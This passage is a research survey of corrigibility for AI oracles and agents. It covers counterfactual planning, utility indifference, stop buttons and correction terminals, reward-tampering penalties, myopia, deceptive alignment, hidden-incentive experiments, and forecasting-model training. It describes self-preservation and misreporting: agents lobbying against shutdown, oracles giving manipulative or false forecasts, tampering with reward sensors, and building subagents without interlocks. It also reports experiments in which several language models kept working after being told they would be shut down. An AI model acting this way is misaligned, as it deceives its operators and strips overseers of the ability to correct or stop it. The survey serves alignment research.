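A capable system might not contain a separate *L*. Richens (2025) notes that researchers have long debated whether human-level AI needs a world model, because such models are useful but hard to learn. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If an agent has low regret, meaning that it performs nearly as well as possible, under various interventions on its environment, then one can reconstruct a causal model from its choices using suitable queries. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to extract an *L*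 from a system trained on reward. But the result depends on which interventions the agent handles well, and an oracle whose screen has never gone blank hasn't shown low regret when the screen is blank.

### Keeping the oracle out of its own model

Each entry in the record pairs a state with the text that the system displayed, so a second learner could use the record to build a model *M* of the system's own policy. Holtman leaves *M* out of all his planning worlds. Some people worry that a system intelligent enough to reason about itself would become confused and dangerous. Holtman answers that his designs never use such self-knowledge to construct a plan.

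Even if the equations leave out *M*, *L* may still contain something like it. Holtman accepts that a system with only partial observations may still learn about its own hardware, perhaps by reading its design documents on the internet. He considers a faulty function, *L*⁻, that ignores the action it receives and computes what the real machine would have done. This function can fit the record perfectly because the record contains only the actions the machine actually took.

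In the blank-screen oracle, such a fault would be hard to notice because the operators would see the oracle's accuracy improve. The planning code supplies a blank screen, but *L*⁻ predicts the behaviour of drivers who have read the usual forecast. If that forecast is 20%, the predicted chance of a shortage is 28%, so the oracle displays 28%. As *L*⁻ learns about each change, the answers climb towards 1/3, as they did under repeated retraining. The oracle still gains nothing by lying, because its choice of text doesn't affect the prediction. But it is now forecasting a world where people read its forecasts, and in the newspaper example it could settle on a 90% chance of a bank run as easily as on 10%.

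Holtman points out that *L*⁻ fails the full *L* ≈ *S* test, which covers actions the machine would never choose. He expects random exploration, which puts such actions into the record, and a preference for simpler functions to keep *L*⁻ from arising. For the oracle, random exploration again means hiding real answers. The preference for simpler functions may be a weaker safeguard in a very capable learner, because if *L* already models computers in detail, modeling one more adds little complexity.

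### Replies and later uses

When Holtman (2021) presented the framework on a forum in *Counterfactual Planning*, it attracted little discussion. The five posts drew 26 comments, 20 of them on a post about the meaning of corrigibility, and none of the posts was mainly about the oracle.

Later in 2021, Holtman's *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* proposed that regulators could require "specifically incorrect world models" in commercial AI. In his example, a company's AI learns which customers are likely to complain to the regulator and treats the others worse, because it counts fines as a cost of doing business. If its world model contained no regulator, it would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

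Editing a trained neural network in this way is an open problem, because its knowledge is spread across a huge number of parameters that are hard to interpret. Holtman instead leaves the network unchanged and places it inside a causal graph that controls its inputs. This suits the oracle well, because engineers can supply a blank screen as input instead of finding where the network represents the screen.

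He admits that traces of the regulator might remain in the model through its secondary effects, and argues that markets can tolerate some gaming. Traces of the oracle's readers in *L* could instead make the forecasts wrong, but they wouldn't give the oracle a reason to manipulate anyone, because the planning code never passes the candidate text to *L*.

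## Stop buttons and correction terminals for counterfactual planners

The blank-screen oracle has no reason to resist shutdown because it plans as if nobody will read what it writes. A system that has to act on the world can't plan this way, because it needs to predict what its actions will do. Its designers can instead try to remove only the off switch's effect on its score. The oldest method for this is utility indifference.

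### Compensation for being switched off

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, watched by a person who will blow it up at the first sign of defection. If the AI loses utility by being blown up, it has a reason to seize the detonator before it defects. If it values the explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, seizing the detonator is a needless complication. The AI may still defect, but the detonator will probably work.

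To do this, the designers choose an event that sets off the explosives. For each possible history up to that point, they compare the average utility of the worlds where the event happens with the average where it doesn't, and add the difference to the utility of every world where it happens. If the average is 1 with the event and 10 without it, they add 9. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the event are then the same however likely the event is. He recommends using a quantum measurement as the event, because if the AI could work out beforehand that one outcome was impossible, the correction would involve dividing zero by zero.

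The forum post *ai indifference through utility manipulation* applies the idea to oracles. An oracle's answers would pass through a quantum process with an infinitesimal chance of erasing them before anyone saw them, much like the erasure event in the counterfactual oracle.

Soares and colleagues worked out a version for an agent that takes an action *a*, sees whether somebody has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. Its normal utility is *U*<sub>N</sub>, and *U*<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a balancing term:

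*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> given no press, after *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> given a press, after *a*].

The first part of the correction term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, but it won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

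### What the balancing term neglects

The same proof shows that the agent won't give up any normal utility to keep its successors stoppable. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button lowers *U*<sub>N</sub> by 0.001 units. If they don't respond, pressing the button lowers *U*<sub>S</sub> by 1,000 units. The agent leaves the feature out, because the balancing term makes up for the 1,000 units and also adds the 0.001 gained by omitting it. Soares and colleagues think this flaw is fairly central to the method and harder to fix than the next one.

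The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". In one example, a coin toss has a utility of 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. The balancing term then gives it a utility of 10 on tails as well.

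An oracle could do this with text alone (this example is an inference, not a published result). Suppose it forecasts a coin toss and its reward is 1 minus the squared error. The honest answer of 50% earns 0.75. The oracle could instead announce that heads is certain and persuade its operators to press the button if the coin lands tails. Its expected reward given no press would then be 1. Utility indifference therefore gives this oracle a reason both to lie and to seek shutdown.

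*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version, in which the system gets compensation only once it reaches the state where somebody can press the button. The system allows the shutdown if avoiding that state would leave it slightly worse off, but not if it can gain slightly by reusing the button's parts. Carey and Everitt prove that indifference can give a weak form of their shutdown guarantee, but they must assume that the human stays vigilant and can still stop the system and any subagents. Those assumptions cover much of what one would want the method to provide.

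### A car factory that lobbies

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build 10 cars, or build 9 and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying. A petrol car earns 2 until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after the sixth step. The agent obeys the button, but it lobbies to delay the button press whenever it has any power to do so.

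Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the button press. At 1.5, the agent still lobbied to delay the press. At 2 it stopped, because electric cars now gave the same reward as petrol cars had before. At 2.5 it lobbied to have the button pressed sooner. Designers would need to know the right value in advance, and if people set it only when they press the button, the agent can lobby them about that too. Holtman credits Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, with the insight that the agent can compute the balancing value itself when the button is pressed.

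A second paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function. At each upload, the agent receives the future reward it expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one. With this term, the simulated agent did not lobby at any of eight levels of lobbying power. It builds petrol cars as though the reward function will never change, and switches to electric ones when the function changes. If the public later changes its mind and goes back to petrol, the agent doesn't interfere, even if going back is a mistake.

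These simulations illustrate the mathematics well, but their agents are all-knowing and don't learn. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* also claims to prove that its design meets all five of the 2015 requirements, including the one about successors, in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. Its second version adds that the later work shows that an agent can meet every requirement and still be less corrigible than one would like.

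### Indifference as a missing path

Holtman dropped the balancing term in the 2021 work on counterfactual planning. An agent in a planning world is indifferent to a node *X* if its expected utility stays the same whatever function the designer writes into *X*. The path test from causal influence diagrams also applies here, so the agent is indifferent to *X* if its decisions can influence *X* but no path leads from *X* to a reward. Designers can always create indifference by deleting or rerouting arrows, although deleting every reward would make the system useless.

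By this definition, the blank-screen oracle is not indifferent to the petrol market. If the designer set that node to "a shortage always happens", the oracle could forecast perfectly and its expected score would rise. A separate protection keeps it from manipulating the market: its text can't affect the market in the planning world.

### Interlocks that the planning world leaves out

Holtman's interlock agent has three safety mechanisms in the learning world. It stops if somebody presses its stop button, if it has run for longer than a set time, or if the expected utility of its best plan exceeds a set limit. The time limit helps if the people in charge become unable to act. The utility limit is meant to stop an agent that suddenly becomes much more powerful, perhaps by improving its own intelligence, before people can react.

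The planning world contains none of these mechanisms, so the modelled agent carries on as before even if people press the button. A plan therefore gains nothing by spending resources to keep the button from being pressed.

The agent in Soares and colleagues' 2015 design plans as though nobody will press the button, a goal that *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) calls "effective disbelief". Holtman's agent makes a different false assumption, that pressing the button does nothing. In the coin example, the little arm no longer helps, because tails is still worth 0 after the press. But people in the planning world now have a button that doesn't work, and they may react badly.

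### Two agents with a terminal

Holtman also compares two agents whose reward function comes from an input terminal. Each starts with a function that counts new paperclips, and each can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10<sup>10000</sup> per step.

| Planner | Action | Reward in first step | Expected reward in second step |
|---|---|---|---|
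| Factual | Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 |
| Factual | Enter the new function | 0 | 10<sup>10000</sup> |
| Counterfactual | Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 |
| Counterfactual | Enter the new function | 0 | At most 10 |

The factual planner correctly predicts that the terminal will determine its later rewards, so it enters the new function. It would fight anyone who tried to stop it even with a 1% chance of winning, since 1% of 10<sup>10000</sup> is still 10<sup>9998</sup>. In the counterfactual planner's model, the function currently in the terminal scores every later step, so entering a new one gains nothing and loses 10 paperclips.

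When people upload a new function, the real system builds its next planning world around that function, so the correction works. Holtman says that this agent behaves exactly like the one with the balancing term, and that the diagram makes the reason much easier to see.

### The incentives that remain

Holtman distinguishes the direct incentive to control a button, which these designs remove, from indirect incentives, which can come from the agent's other goals. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips might threaten to kill people who won't help. Using its model of human psychology, it might predict that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. If the agent projects that the overseers will always reach the button first, blocking it isn't worth trying. If the agent finds a plan that would probably succeed, the plan's expected utility might exceed the limit, which would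 stop the agent in time. Otherwise, as Holtman acknowledges, the agent has become unsafe.

An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal may still take the terminal apart for spare parts. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying parts nearby, so that dismantling the terminal is never the most efficient way to get them.

If the learned model is wrong, an action that looks harmless in the planning world may break an interlock in the real one. If the system explores at random, one of its movements could do the same. Holtman points out that many techniques reduce these risks, but none can provably eliminate them.

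Holtman describes simulations in which the people in the planning world physically attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. The agent plans around that attack, which changes its real behaviour even though the real people have a working terminal and no reason to attack. Holtman warns that making the modelled people stronger may make the real terminal agent more dangerous, although it might seem a sensible way to discourage the agent from starting a fight.

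Finally, the agent may build other agents. It would build them to earn more reward in a planning world without interlocks, so it has no reason to give them any. The utility limit counts the combined power of the agent and the agents it builds, and may stop the original before it finishes the first one. If the limit triggers later, it stops the original but not any agents it has already built. Holtman regards the general problem of stopping such subagents as unsolved.

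### Capping the reward and penalising a breach

An agent can also cheat by tampering with its own hardware. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the computer. The agent could alter the sensor, or change the number where the computer receives it. Even a 1% chance of success is attractive if the number can be enormous.

Holtman caps the reward at, say, 5,000 paperclips per step, which limits the total future reward to some amount *B*. Burglar-alarm sensors guard the paperclip counter and the computer, and each step in which they detect a breach reduces the agent's reward by *β* × *B*. If the agent has a plan that evades the sensors 99% of the time, then with Holtman's penalty factor *β* of 200 it expects to gain at most 0.99*B* and lose 2*B*, so it leaves the hardware alone. The break-even factor is 99, because 0.99*B* = 0.01 × 99*B*. If the plan evaded the sensors 99.9%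 of the time, the break-even factor would be 999 and a penalty factor of 200 would be too low.

A very high factor would lead the agent to divert resources to defending the guarded area, which could endanger bystanders. Holtman therefore suggests a trap, a button that gives more reward than *B* but sits behind sensors whose penalty is slightly higher than that reward. An agent that learns to fool sensors easily would go to this button first, and pressing it would shut the agent down. The agent's planning world also leaves out this interlock, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand.

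### When the only action is text

Holtman does not apply the button, the terminal or the penalties to an oracle, so the rest of this part is analysis based on the definitions.

The first case is a factual oracle with an interlock. Its model includes people who read its text, but in the model the off switch does nothing. The oracle still gives the false petrol forecast of 0%. If it adds up its scores over 100 questions, it also has a reason to reassure its operators, because the modelled operators might smash the screen when the switch fails, and it would then lose the remaining points. Removing only the switch's effect from the model therefore leaves an oracle that lies and may still manipulate people to keep itself running.

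The blank-screen oracle avoids both problems, and the interlocks are easy to add to it. The button and the time limit work in the real world, and no text can influence either in the planning world. The utility limit is less useful. Text can't influence events in the planning world, so a high expected score means that the question is easy. A limit low enough to detect anything might shut the oracle down over an easy question, such as when the next eclipse will occur. Operators could instead track the oracle's expected scores on a fixed set of questions, where a sudden jump would suggest that it had become more capable.

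A terminal would let people change the scoring rule. A factual oracle that adds up its scores would gain by persuading them to enter a rule that gives a very high score to any answer. The blank-screen oracle wouldn't gain from this, provided it plans with the current rule.

The cap on reward doesn't affect an oracle, because a score of 1 minus the squared error can never exceed 1. The breach penalty can cause problems, because the sensors react to any object that enters the guarded area, including an engineer who has come to retrain the machine. A factual oracle would lose points for each visit and could use its answers to keep engineers away. A blank-screen oracle couldn't influence the visits in its planning world, so the penalty would do neither harm nor good.

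This can change if people ask for code or a plan and then carry it out. If they ask what their engineers would have produced, the program still only has to make a forecast. But if they ask which factory design would make the most paperclips, and the program scores each design by simulating what happens when people build it, its search is again comparing the effects of actions, which the builders would carry out.

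| Failure | Forecast from the blank-screen oracle | Plan or code scored by its simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the button to make threats work | Gone: nobody in the model reads a threat | Returns: a step in the plan may block the button |
| Taking the terminal apart | Gone: the text moves nothing in the model | Returns: the design may use its metal |
| Error in the learned model | Remains as a wrong forecast | Remains, and people may build the error |
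| Unsafe exploration | Mostly gone if the only random action is to blank the screen | Returns if the finished program explores |
| Conflict with modelled people | They may attack the machine, but no text can influence them | Returns: the plan may include defences against them |
| Subagents without interlocks | Gone for an ordinary forecast | Returns unless the score rewards an interlock |

Here, people can read a plan and refuse a step, a protection that Holtman's agents lack. This helps a good deal with a two-page plan, but much less with a million lines of code.

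### Recent proofs about corrigibility

Theorems published in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern agents that maximise one measure of success in the real world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a result that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. The result concerns an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. The agent has consistent preferences and cares only about the chances of different outcomes, not about whether somebody tampered with the button. If it prefers what it predicts will happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent the press, and if it prefers what it predicts will happen after a press, it will press the button itself.

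The theorem does not apply to the interlock agent as long as its planning world predicts the same future whether or not the button is pressed. If a press changes what the modelled people do next, the predictions differ and the agent again has a reason to influence the button, which is another form of Holtman's indirect incentive.

Nayebi objects that indifference does not ensure that an agent is honest, or that the systems it creates also accept shutdown (inheritance). The factual oracle's lie about petrol supports the point about honesty. On inheritance, Holtman claims that the 2020 proof covers successors within its model, but the 2021 paper still lists subagents as an open problem.

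Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment with an off action that earns zero forever, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that are mistakenly rewarded. The theorem doesn't establish whether Holtman's planners can meet the requirements, because the planners choose their actions in a model where tampering brings no benefit. The theorem also assumes that the reward after shutdown is fixed at zero, which rules out a balancing term.

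Nayebi's scheme gives an assistant five utility functions. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task utility ranges from −1 to 1. The assistant then loses 20 points by acting without approval, while truthfulness, low impact and the task can offset at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points in Nayebi's condition.

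This explicit reward for waiting has an advantage over relying on the assistant's uncertainty about what people want. Nayebi cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information can reduce an ordinary assistant's incentive to wait, whereas in Nayebi's scheme the extra information does not change that incentive.

The guarantee for many rounds of interaction holds only if the assistant discounts the future steeply. Each safety margin must exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the sum of the weights, where *γ* is how much the next round counts compared with this one, and the task's weight is multiplied by its largest possible utility. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than that function's own weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight. The condition therefore requires 8*γ*/(1 − *γ*) to be below 1, so *γ* must be below 1/9. Nayebi doesn't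 state this limit, but it follows from the conditions. Such an assistant is nearly myopic, which would suit an oracle scored on one answer at a time but not an agent with long projects.

The scheme also fits oracles poorly because the assistant can send messages while it waits for approval. Approval therefore comes too late to stop a persuasive message, and the protection depends on the truthfulness function. That function checks whether each sentence is true of the present state of the world and of what the assistant has observed. It would have to be extended to judge a 20% forecast for next week, and it doesn't penalise a misleading selection of true sentences.

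Nayebi's theorem assumes that any system the assistant creates receives the same five utility functions. An oracle that writes code does not run it, so whoever does would have to make sure that the resulting system has those functions. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so operators could test an oracle's code this way before using it, but a program that disabled its off switch one step after the test ended would pass.

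## Whether training produces the predictor the design assumes

A scoring rule, an erasure event or an influence diagram can show which answers would give an oracle the highest score, but not what a trained network will do. Training adjusts a network's parameters until it does well on a set of examples, and very different networks can do equally well on the same examples. Holtman's blank-screen oracle partly avoids this problem because engineers write its planning code, but language models have no hand-written planning code.

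### Different predictors with the same training score

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on past questions. Its answers couldn't have influenced the outcomes, so the examples don't show how it will treat answers that can influence outcomes. The designers want a *consequence-blind* predictor, which chooses its answer without considering the answer's effects. But a *causal* predictor, which does consider those effects, would fit the examples just as well. So would an *acausal* predictor, which also treats its answer as evidence about what similar systems will say.

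The petrol market can illustrate where the causal and acausal predictors differ (this example is not from the post). Suppose two companies run copies of the same oracle, and each copy's forecast reaches half of the drivers. If the copies announce *p* and *q*, the chance of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.2*p* + 0.2*q*. Both predictors minimise their expected squared error.

| Predictor | Report if nobody reads either forecast | Report if drivers read both | Chance of a shortage once they have |
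|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Causal | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Acausal | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The causal predictor treats the other copy's forecast as fixed and sets its own below the true chance. The acausal predictor expects the other copy to give the same answer, so it counts the influence of both forecasts and announces 0. The company could not tell which of the three predictors it had trained, even by testing it on a million questions with hidden answers.

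The consequence-blind row assumes a predictor that describes a market without forecasts. Rubi and Johannes point out that a consequence-blind predictor might instead accurately model the computer it runs on but not connect that computer with its own choice. It could then reach a self-consistent answer, here 1/3, by predicting a copy of itself that is predicting another copy, and so on.

Asking about a world without the forecast doesn't guarantee consequence-blindness either. Rubi and Johannes compare this to asking a person who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world where nobody reads its answer, yet choose that answer for its effect on real readers. Rubi and Johannes would prefer a model that doesn't know it has readers, but removing that knowledge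 would take much better tools for interpreting networks, or training data from which the model couldn't infer that machines make predictions.

### Myopia and one-episode rewards

Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle very likely has to be myopic to be safe, and that myopia may be close to sufficient. An oracle that isn't myopic counts later scores, which gives it reasons to resist shutdown and retraining, even under random erasure.

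Designers can easily write a reward that covers one episode, but this doesn't make the trained model myopic. The reward determines which behaviour training reinforces, but myopia is a property of the resulting model. A model that aims for accuracy over its whole lifetime gives the same answers as a myopic one as long as its answers can't affect which questions come next. Rubi and Johannes find it at least plausible that ordinary training produces myopic models by default, but they know of no current method that could guarantee or check this.

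An oracle can fail to be myopic if it aims for its past forecasts to turn out right. Suppose it said in January that a company would probably go bankrupt by June, and in March somebody asks it about the company's main supplier. It then has a reason to word the March answer so that the bankruptcy happens. An oracle that only tries to make the best forecast at the time has no such reason. In training, neither kind of oracle ever gets a chance to make an earlier forecast come true, so both score equally well.

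A myopic predictor that reasons acausally can fail too. It might accept a slightly worse score now because this choice is evidence that its past and future answers will make similar sacrifices for its benefit. A myopic predictor might also use effects on later questions to choose between two self-consistent answers that score equally well, like the 10% and 90% forecasts of a bank run. Rubi and Johannes consider this tiebreaking dangerous but can't see how training would produce it.

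Designers could instead define myopia by time, so that the system cares only about, say, the next hour. Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic about this. If the system values how its unresolved forecasts look at the end of the hour, it can gain immediately by influencing what people expect. If it values only forecasts that resolve within the hour, it has no reason to answer longer-term questions well.

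### Self-fulfilling answers that training never rewarded

A model trained only on past or hidden questions has never changed an outcome with its forecasts, but it may well have learned that forecasts can do this. Its training data probably includes accounts of bank runs, and a very capable model could infer which answers would come true because people read them.

In an extreme version of this worry, an oracle asked to complete a piece of text considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over and filled the solar system with copies of whichever completion would turn the oracle hostile. That completion would then be the most common one by far, so the oracle writes it, turns hostile and carries out the takeover. This seems far-fetched, because the oracle would have to find the takeover likely before writing the text that causes it.

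The usual reply is that training never rewarded such answers, so it never strengthened a habit of comparing answers by their effects. A model can know that a false forecast would score well without choosing its forecasts on that basis. This is a good reply to the claim that training teaches manipulation. But training on these questions doesn't penalise the habit either, so the result depends on which procedure for choosing answers the network happened to learn.

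Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect training to produce an honest predictor, one that reports its estimates. A predictor that maximises its expected score also has to estimate the probabilities, but it must then work out which report would score best. In training this is always its original estimate, so the extra calculation is wasted and the simpler honest procedure has an advantage. An honest predictor may still take its readers into account, but it has no preference for a self-consistent forecast of 90% over one of 60%.

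*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways manipulation can arise even if no gradient passes through a forecast's effects. The model may contain a search, built by its designers or produced by training, that compares possible forecasts by expected score. A model trained on historical data may generalise badly once it can influence outcomes. Developers or markets may also keep using the predictors that score best, which is a form of selection outside the gradient.

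### Whether prediction is an easy goal to instil

The *inner alignment* problem is how to get a trained model to pursue the goal its training rewarded. In the worst failure, *deceptive alignment*, the model has some other goal and predicts well during training only because doing so helps it achieve that goal later. Such an oracle would have a strong reason to resist retraining, whatever its scoring rule.

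Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction presents the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, mainly because the goal is simple. Any capable model needs a detailed picture of the world, so they compare how much more information it takes to specify each goal. "Satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. A deceptive model with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, can leave out those details and infer what its overseers want to see whenever it needs to. It may therefore be simpler than the aligned model, and training tends to favour simpler models. But once a model has a picture of the world, the goal of predicting the next observation takes very little extra information to specify, so a deceptive model would be hardly any simpler than a genuine predictor.

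They add that a deceptive model needs to know about its own situation and plan for the long term, but ordinary language-model training, which consists of predicting the next piece of text, gives a model little reason to learn about its situation and doesn't directly reward long-term planning.

The opposing case is that a predictor with its own goals could score equally well, because good predictions also help it get through training. Hubinger made the general argument for deception earlier, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and he and his colleagues accept much of it in the 2023 paper. A predictor needs a rule for what counts as its observations, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and this rule has to cover unfamiliar situations. "Answer in whatever way gains the most power" might be a shorter rule that produces the same answers in training. However, a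 deceptive model also needs a rule for measuring its own goal, so Hubinger and colleagues expect the result to depend mostly on whether that rule is simpler than the predictor's rule for what counts as its observations.

They also concede that a model has to predict people, who plan ahead, so it will contain planning machinery, which later training could repurpose. Knowing about its own situation also eventually improves the model's predictions. Even a predictor without hidden goals might treat the rest of the world as a computing resource for making better predictions, and they think this fault would be very hard to detect from its behaviour.

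Counterfactual questions make deception easier, because often nobody can check the answers. Random erasure provides a check, but Hubinger and colleagues are wary of relying on checks to contain a deceptive model. The model may recognise when somebody is checking, or it may need only one unchecked answer to cause a catastrophe. It may also gamble, since with a 1% chance of erasure, people would read a harmful answer 99% of the time. Erasure therefore gives little protection against a system that scores well to hide its deception.

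The case that a model is a predictor is weaker once developers fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a high reward. After training for helpfulness, the model might still be predicting what a helpful assistant would write, or it might have become an agent that pursues the reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility plausible but uncertain. They suggest penalising the model for moving too far from its original predictions, or mixing ordinary prediction into the later training.

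*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges a similar objection to its proposal, that a predictor might develop goals its training never rewarded. A later section covers its training method and the argument that dangerous predictors are too rare for training to find by accident. Both sides compare how simple different models are, but nobody can yet read the models' internal workings well enough to settle the matter. Hubinger and colleagues want interpretability tools that could at least detect the precursors of deception, such as long-term goals.

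### Small experiments with hidden incentives

Experiments offer some evidence that a training method can bring out an incentive that the reward seems to exclude. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes very simple tests in which a learner can do better by changing its own future data.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the other number easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient training almost never led learners to make this false prediction.

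Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, learners often came to make the false prediction, even though the loss function was unchanged. Keeping whichever version of an oracle scores best in deployment is a similar kind of selection.

The second test used an agent rather than a predictor. In each round the agent could defect or cooperate. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in that round and raised it by a whole point in the next. Training counted only the current round's score, so a myopic agent would always defect. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method did defect, but agents trained with population-based training often cooperated. They did so even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon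 can't be the whole explanation.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, failed without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, cooperation usually followed cooperation and scored 0, while defection usually followed defection and scored −½. These averages made cooperation look better than it was. In effect, the learner treated its action as evidence about its previous one, much as an acausal predictor would, though it could not reason about copies of itself.

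As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any sacrifice it made benefited another learner. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, though agents in one small population still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where networks predicted which articles users would click and the articles shown changed users' interests and loyalty. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also produced a larger shift in who used the service and what they liked. It increased the shift among networks with an accuracy above 60% and reduced it among weaker ones. This is a little worrying because results from weak predictors may not extrapolate to strong ones. However, the simulation was built so that recommendations would change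 users, and the networks had only one layer.

Hudson tested whether retraining can remove manipulation after a predictor has learned it. Small networks predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker, and the training signal deliberately included the predictions' effect on which action was chosen. The networks became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about the actions overall, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Hudson then removed that effect from the training signal, which is like training on historical data. This reduced the manipulation, but training two differing predictions against each other reduced it faster and further. Correction therefore worked at least partly in this toy setting, where the networks could not anticipate or resist it.

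### Language models trained to forecast

Experiments with language models mostly test whether training improves their forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated questions. The reward was the negative squared error, and the model saw each question only once, in chronological order. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

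| Forecaster | Average squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Lower is better in both columns. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The small trained model did better than o1, a leading model of its time, but much worse than the market.

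The failures are more relevant to oracle design than the scores. With GRPO, a standard training method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The scoring rule was proper, but GRPO adjusts the scores before using them. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the spread of scores in the group.

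Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 90% and 100%. With raw scores, the honest forecast is better by 0.01 on average, because the overconfident forecast loses more on the rare miss than it gains on the hits. After division by the spread, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The overconfident forecast scores better nine times out of ten, so it now averages +0.8. Removing the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, although the model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Designers therefore have to check the update rule as well as the score before they conclude that training rewards honesty.

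*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough training, and takes this as a sign that the model isn't properly searching and reasoning. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If an event with a 30% chance happens, training favours whatever reasoning made it seem likely.

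*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that its training objective is highest for honest forecasts, provided no information about the outcomes leaks to the model. Even without leaks, the proof doesn't fully cover the practical version of the logarithmic score, which has to set a minimum probability. The proof also shows only which model would score best, not whether training finds it.

These forecasters mostly learn from questions that have already resolved, and training on such questions never rewards influence over events. *FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to the dangerous case because its model forecasts events that haven't happened yet and learns from the results. The researchers tested the model on the same 500 questions after each of eight days of training, and its forecasts improved. If people acted on such forecasts before the events, the training could start to reward influence. The model also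 chooses its own web searches, so it already does slightly more than an oracle would.

Accuracy and calibration on questions like these can't distinguish between the candidate predictors. A more direct test would be to tell a trained forecaster how drivers react to forecasts, then ask it the petrol question twice, once saying that drivers will read its forecast and once saying that they won't. If it reports 0 only when drivers will read the forecast, that would suggest it is maximising its score.

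### Shutdown tests on agents

The best-known experiments on shutdown test agents that have a task and tools. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen language models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that the command for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

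The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else.

In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown entirely once they knew that complying meant continuing to request the next task. They also complied when the researchers told the models they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This suggests that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the experiment used one harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model.

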